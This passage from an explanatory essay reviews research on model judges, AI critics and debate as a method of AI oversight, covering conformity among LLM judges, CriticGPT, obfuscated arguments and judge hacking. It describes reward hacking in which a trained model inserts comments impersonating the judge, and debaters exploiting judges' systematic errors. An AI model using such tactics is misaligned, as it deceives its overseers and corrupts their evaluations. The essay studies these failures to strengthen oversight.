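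This is a very clear demonstration of sensitivity, but the puzzles made a *c* of zero easier to achieve. The intuitive answer is wrong, so a person who gets one of them right has usually worked out why. The experiments with Paul and Linda also excluded people who chose the right answer but could not justify it. Reviewers and jurors may reach the right verdict partly by luck, and people are easier to talk out of a right verdict when they have no good reason for it.

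Groups did almost as well face to face. Trouche and colleagues had 98 Swiss students solve the puzzle about Paul and Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of right answers rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which somebody had started with the right answer adopted it. (The researchers excluded one other group, whose members decided that widowers might count as neither married nor unmarried.) In five of the 11, one person persuaded others who all agreed on the wrong answer, and in four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong.

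To check whether these students understood the answer or had just gone along with it, the researchers gave them two new puzzles, one with the same structure and one in which the familiar answer would be wrong. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. That is much better than their classmates did on their first attempts, but the other 24 may have agreed with the answer without fully understanding it.

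*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) reports that the correct but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin explained when to expect such results. Truth wins, he argued, when an answer is demonstrable, and together with Ellis he set out four conditions for this in 1986:

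- The group agrees on a system of rules, such as arithmetic or logic, for deciding what is right.
- It has enough information to find the answer.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody shows it to them.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

The Wason task meets all four. People who didn't think of turning over the 7 can still see, once somebody points it out, that a vowel on the other side would break the rule.

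When a condition fails, confidence matters more. Trouche and colleagues also gave French ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price feels like losing the first gain. The right answer prevailed in only 8 of the 13 groups where a child had started with it, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems. Children who had added up the amounts correctly could show their sum, but they probably couldn't explain why the other reasoning was wrong. A rebuttal may therefore need to explain the mistake as well as give the right answer.

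In another study, 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation. They had probably never learned the distinction, so no classmate could have used it to convince them. On estimates and questions of perception, where nobody can prove an answer in a few minutes, the group tends to follow its more confident members.

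Peer review falls between these cases. The reviewers in the trial by Liu and colleagues had only to look at the working graph, and an author can similarly demonstrate that a reviewer misread a figure, but can't demonstrate in the same way that a paper is novel enough for a leading conference. The incentives differ too. According to the research summary in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when people disagree but have a common interest in the answer, whereas authors want a higher score whether or not they deserve one.

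### Seven model judges and their peers

Researchers can use language models to test all three causes on the same cases. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether 600 short programs were correct, and checked each program by running it on a full set of tests. The models first answered independently. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six models' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and answered again.

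One round removed nearly all disagreement. Among the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, then to 99.3% after two more rounds. The majority's accuracy hardly changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Excluding a few ties, 96.3% of the verdict changes in the first round were towards the majority the judge had just seen.

Shu's controls suggest an explanation other than conformity for the last figure. The judges redid their second answer under other conditions, always starting from the same first verdicts. The results below are for the 280 programs with usable verdicts in all these conditions.

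| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous afterwards | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, just a request to look again carefully | 83.6% | 80% |
| Made-up verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% | 92% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Unanimity started at 43.2%. Asking judges to look again, without telling them anything about their peers, raised it by 40 points. Showing them their peers' real verdicts added 6 points, and including the reasons added 4.3 (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Judges changed about the same share of verdicts in all four conditions, between 10.4% and 11.8%, so most of the changes after the full discussion would probably have happened without it.

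The controls also make the 96.3% less striking. Judges who looked again on their own converged so much that most of their changes must have been towards the majority, even though they had not seen the majority view. We should expect this if they were correcting careless mistakes, because the majority was usually right.

Made-up peer verdicts should show whether judges follow a majority that carries no information. Shu found that 89.5% of changes in this condition were towards the invented majority, and concluded that the judges were following noise. But each invented verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' real habits. With six verdicts on display, the majority is "correct" about 99% of the time when there is no tie. The finding therefore means nearly the same as "about 90% of the changes were from 'incorrect' to 'correct'". Judges could have produced it while ignoring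 the invented verdicts, if a second look made them more lenient. Repeating the test with half of the invented majorities set to "incorrect" would show which explanation is right.

Some judges deferred to the others. One correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers thought the program was correct. In the deliberating panels that Carro and colleagues tested, judges in the minority also gave way far more often than those in the majority. False claims of consensus were among the most effective challenges in *Jagged Judges*.

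Joining a majority can be the right thing to do. Suppose that seven judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and one of them learns that the other six all disagree with it. If the judges make mistakes independently, the odds that the six are right are

(0.7/0.3)⁶ × (0.3/0.7) = (0.7/0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

and the lone judge should switch. If the six always make the same mistakes, they count as one opinion and the odds are even. Language models' mistakes are strongly correlated, according to research that Shu cites, so six of them agreeing is worth much less than 69 to 1.

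The models also varied in how often they changed their verdicts, from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. Their ranking was almost identical when the peers were made up, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so it doesn't depend on what the peers actually thought. The models that changed most aren't necessarily more conformist, because they might also change their verdicts most often when they simply look again. Shu notes that accuracy, calibration or style of response could explain the ranking too.

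These results mostly describe easy cases. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge gave an answer the software could not read, which happened most on contested programs. Of the programs dropped in the first round, 31% had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 4% of those kept. One model caused most of the dropped programs, and with that model excluded, unanimity still rose from 55% to 95%. But arguments or majorities might matter more on the hard programs that Shu dropped.

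When judges stop disagreeing, their errors become harder to find. Before the judges saw one another's verdicts, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, with no dissent on any of them. Checking only the programs judges disagreed on would have caught two thirds of the errors at the start and none at the end. Just asking judges to look again removes much of this signal, so an institution should record their first verdicts and decide which to check before it asks for second ones.

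Reasons may have contributed little in this experiment more because they came without proof than because the judges were hard to persuade. A fault in a program is often demonstrable in Laughlin's sense, because one input that produces the wrong output proves the program is faulty. But Shu's judges saw only short excerpts of one another's opinions, and never the result of running a program. A dissenting judge could claim that there was a bug, but could not show the others the program failing.

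## What must the critic know, and what must the judge check?

A critic can sometimes supply the proof Shu's judges lacked, such as an input that makes a program fail. Whether this makes the judge more accurate depends on how often the critic is right and what the judge does with the criticism.

### Critics that help people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested early model critics as assistants to human reviewers. They asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some reviewers also saw eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These reviewers listed about 50% more flaws than reviewers without help, in roughly the same time.

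The longer lists may include bad criticisms that reviewers adopted from the model, so the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries also judged the other criticisms, and they accepted 71% of those from assisted reviewers and 73% of those from unassisted ones as valid. So the model didn't make reviewers noticeably less careful, but assisted reviewers made more criticisms of both kinds. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

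The experiment is better evidence about finding faults than about judging well. When reviewers rated model-written summaries, the critic's help lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knew the right ratings, and the critic had to offer criticisms even of a perfect summary, so it could only push ratings down.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Contractors hid bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did.

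The models also reported trivial or non-existent problems far more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list and could delete, edit or add comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. These assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had already rated flawless. Whenever it reported a problem, someone reread the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second reviewers who saw no criticisms rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

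That comparison probably exaggerates how much the criticisms helped reviewers spot problems. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had selected, so the rate could be higher just because CriticGPT was good at selecting suspicious answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted false complaints. Neither OpenAI study measured how often a false complaint made someone abandon a correct verdict.

Newer experiments with people have not filled this gap. Carro et al. and Rahman et al. compared debate with consultancy, so their results don't show what a lone critic adds to a reviewer's own reading. Current models would surely find more bugs than CriticGPT did, but it is less clear how their false alarms would affect reviewers.

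### A critic that may agree

The evidence on model judges is newer and includes the judges' verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal had a model, the proposer, write its own answer to a problem. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden document to quote from.

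In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer instead of an assigned one, and there was no critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2. In each one, the solver works out from a few examples how one grid turns into another, and the answer must match the correct grid exactly.

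Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge who approved everything would have looked quite accurate. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1. It starts with the right answers and takes two shares: *P*, the share of approved answers that were right, and *R*, the share of right answers that the judge approved. It combines them as

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

which is high only if both shares are high. The same calculation for wrong answers uses rejections instead of approvals, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who approves all of them is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

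Judges had a higher macro-F1 with debate than with consultancy in three of the five speaker-judge pairs. On code, the gain was 14 points for Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B. On puzzles, it was 14 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and 16 points for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs, gpt-oss-120B judged by gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-35B judged by Qwen3-4B, both on code. Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges rejected more wrong answers, while rejecting hardly any more right ones.

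Debate's gain over consultancy on code depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check the program itself. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancies and about the same in debates, so the gain fell from 14 points to 7.

Macro-F1 can also give a higher score to a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly between approval and rejection, even if the verdicts are no better. A reader raised this objection in the comments on a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The researchers replied that two judges guessing at random, at the observed approval rates, would differ by only about one point of macro-F1 on the code pair that gained 14. They also reported smaller but real gains in plain accuracy, of 7.6 points for that pair and about 11 points for each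 of the puzzle pairs.

The choice of tasks matters too, because a faulty answer key can make good criticism look bad. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the same team found that judges approved 90% of failing programs after a debate and 30% without one. They traced this to the tasks, 57% of which had at least one flaw. For example, one test required three files with the same name, which no real folder can hold. Correct programs failed that test, and a judge who approved them was marked wrong.

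### A critic who knows more than the judge

The researchers identified two conditions that separated the pairs that gained from those that did not. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy figures below, calculated from the paper's error rates, show this pattern.

| Speakers and judge | Judge, seeing only the answer | Critic | Judge, after debate |
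|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 75% | 76% | 78% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge, and the debate brought the judge to within 3 points of the critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its judge.

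Advocates of debate often point out that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. This was true of every speaker in the experiment, including the two that didn't help their judges. The speakers solved 60 to 74% of the problems, but judged 76 to 91% of answers correctly. A speaker's ability to check answers is of little use if the judge can check them equally well alone.

The best evidence for the first condition comes from a rerun in which only the judge changed. The researchers gave the same code debates to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the speeches. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic, but scored almost the same after a debate.

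Extra text or computation does not seem to explain the gains. On code, the researchers replaced the critic with a second proposer that independently wrote and defended an answer. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 6 points for the smaller one.

A critic must also be able to explain the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could tell that a summary was flawed without being able to write a criticism showing why. They saw no clear evidence that this gap closed as models grew. If the same is true of newer models, a critic's accuracy at judging answers right or wrong will overstate how much it can help a judge who wants reasons.

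### A judge who checks

The second condition is that the judge must treat a criticism as a claim to check. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts from each pair and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program step by step, or had only summarised what the speakers said.

| Judge | Checked, with no critic | Checked, with a critic |
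|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The gpt-oss judge usually checked an answer when it had no critic to listen to, and usually stopped checking when it had one.

One of the debates on code shows how checking helps. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which certain sizes add up to a requested total. For *n* points, no total below 2*n* − 1 is possible, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. With a critic, the judge worked out the 2*n* − 1 limit for itself, tried three points and a total of 3, and saw that the program accepted an impossible request.

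In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program had no such case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence. Mock jurors have also failed to take into account a flaw that a lawyer explained to them, but they did not invent evidence that the flaw was absent.

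It is not certain that checking caused the gains. Nobody compared Claude's ratings with a person's, although a few misread transcripts could not explain a fall from 67–82% to 16–31%. A more serious problem is that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right but 0.47 when the critic was wrong, according to Elasky and colleagues. This judge had done its own work in nearly all of the correct verdicts that Claude reviewed.

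Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, so some fall is expected. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges mostly accepted the critic's view without checking it, and the accuracy table fits this, since judges' final accuracy was so close to their critics'. If they are right, the gains came mainly from following a more accurate model, and the judge would offer little protection against a mistaken or dishonest critic.

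Telling a judge to check more carefully can backfire. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge, which had been told to verify everything independently, reported a bug in one line, but the line above it ruled out the case that would have triggered the bug. The judge then worked through an example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

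Five pairs are also too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from the effect of general ability. Both conditions held in the three pairs with the most capable models and failed in the other two. An experiment could separate these effects by pairing a strong critic with a judge that seldom checks, and a weak critic with a judge that always checks.

The follow-up post added mathematics problems. On these, the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, did better with debate than with consultancy, with a macro-F1 of 0.75 against 0.68. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so the critic had merely offset the harm done by the proposer's defence. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15 points in mathematics, but it beat the answer alone by only about a third of that. The three successful pairs' results on code and puzzles are sturdier, because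 debate's advantage over the answer alone was about as large as its advantage over consultancy, or larger.

### Whether replies help

In all these experiments, the critic's opening statement seems to have produced nearly all of debate's effect. The researchers removed the later speeches, so the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first assessment of it. In the three pairs that had gained from debate, 94 to 99% of verdicts stayed the same, and macro-F1 did not change significantly. In the Google DeepMind experiments, running debates for one round instead of three also led to no significant loss.

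In the weakest pair, replies changed Qwen3-4B's verdict from rejection to approval on 104 programs and from approval to rejection on 28, but macro-F1 did not improve.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found that replies could help when it used the judge's verdicts to choose between answers. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each question, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 replies to each criticism. It then selected answers that were likely to win the judge's approval and measured how often they were right.

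When the judge saw only the answers, choosing the ones it rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. The chosen answers were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming problems and on an older set of grid puzzles. But on formal mathematical proofs, the reply lowered accuracy. Selecting the most effective criticisms instead of ordinary ones made essentially no difference on any of the three tasks.

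These results come from only 28 questions, and they don't necessarily conflict with the finding that replies change few verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether a reply helps a judge assess one given answer. Arcadia's researchers picked winners from a large pool, which favours answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, and a reply may matter more under that kind of selection. Their judge also had to give its verdict immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so it may have relied more on the speakers' reasoning. That would fit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports that extra reply rounds during training help more when the judge is weaker.

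One good criticism is probably enough for a single verdict on a checkable problem, and it costs less than a full debate. On the puzzles, a full debate between the Claude models cost about twice as much per problem as the critic's opening and a verdict.

### How selective a critic has to be

The net-gain condition shows how much a critic's false alarms matter. The table applies it to 1,000 verdicts from the invented evaluator described earlier, with *a* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1.

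| What the critic challenges | Errors corrected | Right verdicts lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 60 | 80 | 78% |
| 60% of wrong verdicts, 20% of right ones | 36 | 16 | 82% |
| 60% of wrong verdicts, no right ones | 36 | 0 | 83.6% |
| All wrong verdicts, 20% of right ones | 60 | 16 | 84.4% |

The evaluator is equally easy to sway in every row, and only the choice of targets differs.

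A critic that can only find fault resembles the case in the first row of the table. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-marking system in which one model argues for an essay, another argues against it, and a third, the judge, decides the mark. When the judge received only the arguments against the essay, its marks had almost no relation to the reference marks.

McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more problems, which caught more real bugs but produced more false alarms, and they didn't know which balance would help reviewers most. The same arithmetic applies here. For the invented evaluator, each extra challenge to a wrong verdict gains 0.3 right verdicts on average, and each extra challenge to a right one loses 0.1. A longer list therefore helps if it adds fewer than three false alarms for every real error. In general, the limit is *r*/*c*, which falls to one for reviewers who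 change right and wrong verdicts equally readily.

This assumes the reviewers' rates stay the same, but they may not. Arcadia's critics, which could not reason before writing, often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The researchers say this made the judge less likely to accept anything the critic said. False alarms can therefore lower *r* as well as waste the reviewer's time.

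Real critics can be much more selective than the one in the table's second row. In the experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, the larger Qwen critic disagreed with 73% of wrong programs and only 5% of right ones. On puzzles, the Gemini critic disagreed with 78% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. Even the weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, disagreed with 63% of wrong programs and 16% of right ones.

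False alarms were rarer on puzzles than on code, probably because they were harder to make convincing. A judge can check a supposed rule against the puzzle's examples, but a false account of what a program does may look plausible if the judge can't run it. In one debate, a critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program and concluded that it printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

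These percentages measure how often critics objected to wrong *answers*, but the net-gain condition depends on how often they challenge wrong *verdicts*. The gpt-oss critic disagreed with 47% of wrong programs and only 4% of right ones, yet its judge gained nothing. A judge working alone will already reject many wrong programs, so an objection helps only when it is to a wrong answer that the judge would otherwise have approved.

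Overall accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to choosing a critic. Every critic in these experiments came from the same company as its judge, and related models may well miss the same errors. A critic from another company could be more useful without being more accurate overall, if it catches errors the judge misses.

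## Can AI oversight rely on one system exposing another's flaws?

A critic that catches flaws its judge misses is useful with today's models, but advocates of debate want a procedure that still works when AI systems give answers no person could fully check, such as a proof thousands of pages long. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI safety via debate* that such a procedure might exist. They proposed training a model by having it debate copies of itself, with a human judge deciding which copy earns the reward. If honest answers win these debates, the trained model should also answer honestly outside them.

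### How one small check can settle a large question

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16, where this short range stands in for one too long for the judge to count. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The right answer is six, but Alice says seven, and Bob disputes it. Alice must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob must say which of the two counts is wrong. They repeat this with the half Bob picks.

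| Range in dispute | Alice's count, first half | Alice's count, second half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 | 3 | Second |
| 9–16 | 1 | 2 | Second |
| 13–16 | 1 | 1 | Second |
| 15–16 | 1 (15 is prime) | 0 (16 is not) | First |

Alice's two counts must add up to the total she is defending, so her extra prime must be in one of the halves. The judge checks the additions and one fact, that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. If Alice had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number. Each step halves the range, so a debate over a range of a million numbers takes only 20 steps.

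Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge limited to quick checks can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding perfect play in Go when the number of moves is limited.

For most questions, arithmetic can't expose a lie. In another example from Irving and colleagues, a judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters expect to be decisive, not a full comparison of the two places. Debate of this kind favours honesty only if it is "harder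 to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues presented as a claim to test.

Their own test was small. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one of them argued for the wrong digit. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six that the debaters chose. The latter figure fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to name it in advance, so it helps to make debaters commit to an answer first. Neither program could fake a pixel, just as the debaters in the later reading experiments couldn't fake a quotation.

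### What the argument asks of the judge

The debaters do most of the work, but the judge still has to do several things well:

- Check the last step correctly, even if it contains terms the judge has never met.
- Follow the argument when it contradicts something the judge already believes.
- Rule against a debater whose opponent exposes one decisive falsehood, even if the debater's other points remain appealing.
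- Settle on a view before the debate ends. If every new statement swings the judge to the other side, the result depends on who speaks last.
- Accept that a question can't be answered, but only when a debater has shown why.

Judges can miss a flaw even when a debater correctly points it out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 12 debates on logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. The researchers traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Judges may also struggle to hold a stable view. The models in *Jagged Judges* changed at least a quarter of their verdicts under scripted challenges.

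Debate also suits some questions badly because it follows a single line of argument. Whether a drug works, for example, may depend on fifty studies, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary, but they weren't sure that this would give the right answer in general.

### When nobody can find the flaw

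Bob could refute Alice because he knew which half of her count was wrong. If the range were very long, he might not know. The original theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest opponent can exploit that.

Barnes and Christiano encountered what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, when people debated physics questions, many of them from a book of counterintuitive puzzles. Debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments to which their opponents had no short reply, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024).

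A second example uses primes. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to find out that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If only one of those claims is false and Bob has to guess which, he has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it, so he will almost certainly lose even though he knows that the argument is wrong.

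*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), offered a partial solution, in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. But debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

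Suppose Alice, the prover, makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the estimator, knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks to challenge is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, she gains even less. But if all ten claims are true and Alice can prove it, she can pick any of them, say that Bob's estimate is too low, and win. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an estimator who unfairly doubts an honest prover eventually loses more than he gained.

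Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from winning while using little more computation than the prover. They also proved that an honest prover can win if she knows whether her own smaller claims are true and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

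In the paper's example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that conclusion would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because a 5% chance of error in each part can add up to a 50% chance of error in the whole.

This requirement limits what the method can do. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. With *d* = 3, the reward is 1/16 when ρ is 2 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Bob needs far more computation to make estimates precise enough that their errors don't outweigh the smaller reward. His workload also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, the protocol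 rejects the answer because it doesn't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed. The theorem also assumes well-trained debaters. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* describes the first attempt to train language models to play the game, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. It reports misaligned incentives even though the rewards closely matched the theory.

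### Errors that a debater can aim for

Even if Bob can always find the flaw, both kinds of debate depend on a correct human verdict at the end. In the earlier count from 1 to 16, a judge who mistakenly believes that 15 is prime but is right about the other 15 numbers would score 94% on a test of all 16. Yet Alice can win every time by claiming seven primes and putting the extra one at 15, as in the table. A single mistaken belief would also be enough in a debate about a million numbers. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against a debater who knows its mistakes.

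Voudouris, Witte and Akata make this argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests juries of varied judges as a remedy. With a jury of three, Alice would need a number that at least two members get wrong. But a larger jury wouldn't help if all the jurors had the same false belief about 15. When Carro and colleagues increased the jury from three to seven copies of the same model, they found no significant improvement. However, the debaters in those experiments argued for assigned answers and weren't searching for claims that the jury would misjudge.

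People make systematic errors too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues had models debate who committed the crime in a detective story. They then rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong early framing, without inventing any facts. The shift in verdicts mentioned earlier favoured whichever debater used the technique, honest or not. This result may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model. The effects might also partly cancel out if both debaters used the same techniques. Even so, a debater could learn to use them during training.

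This is why human judgment appears as a separate premise in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs has two steps:

- Training rewards the right behaviour if it combines debate with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that the model explores enough alternative strategies.
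- Further training during use then keeps the system sufficiently well behaved in settings where the stakes are low.

So debate alone doesn't make the case, and a developer would need separate evidence that the human input is good. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* restates that premise in a form researchers could measure. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. It sketches a debate in which Bob may tamper with some of the judge's answers. Alice would presumably have to find arguments that still hold if a few judgments are wrong, which is similar to the stability requirement.

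It is still unclear how good the judge has to be. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that even slightly unreliable feedback from the judge can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy in what a model learns. It also proves that having the debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate.

### Training a model against a fixed judge

Training can teach a model to exploit a judge's mistakes, even if the model doesn't know them in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. If the judge accepts a misleading solution, the model learns to produce more like it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the judge without doing the task well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that training a model on its own verdicts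 inherently has this problem when there is no reference answer to compare with.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge provides the rewards. The researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also wrote critiques, and its reward for those was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

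Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept unjustified steps.

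With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer during training, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. Without a critic, the peak was 72.6%. When the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers instead of for convincing the judge, it reached 77.3%. The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a fallible judge, but that is only two percentage points. Staying near the peak may matter more than that gain, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

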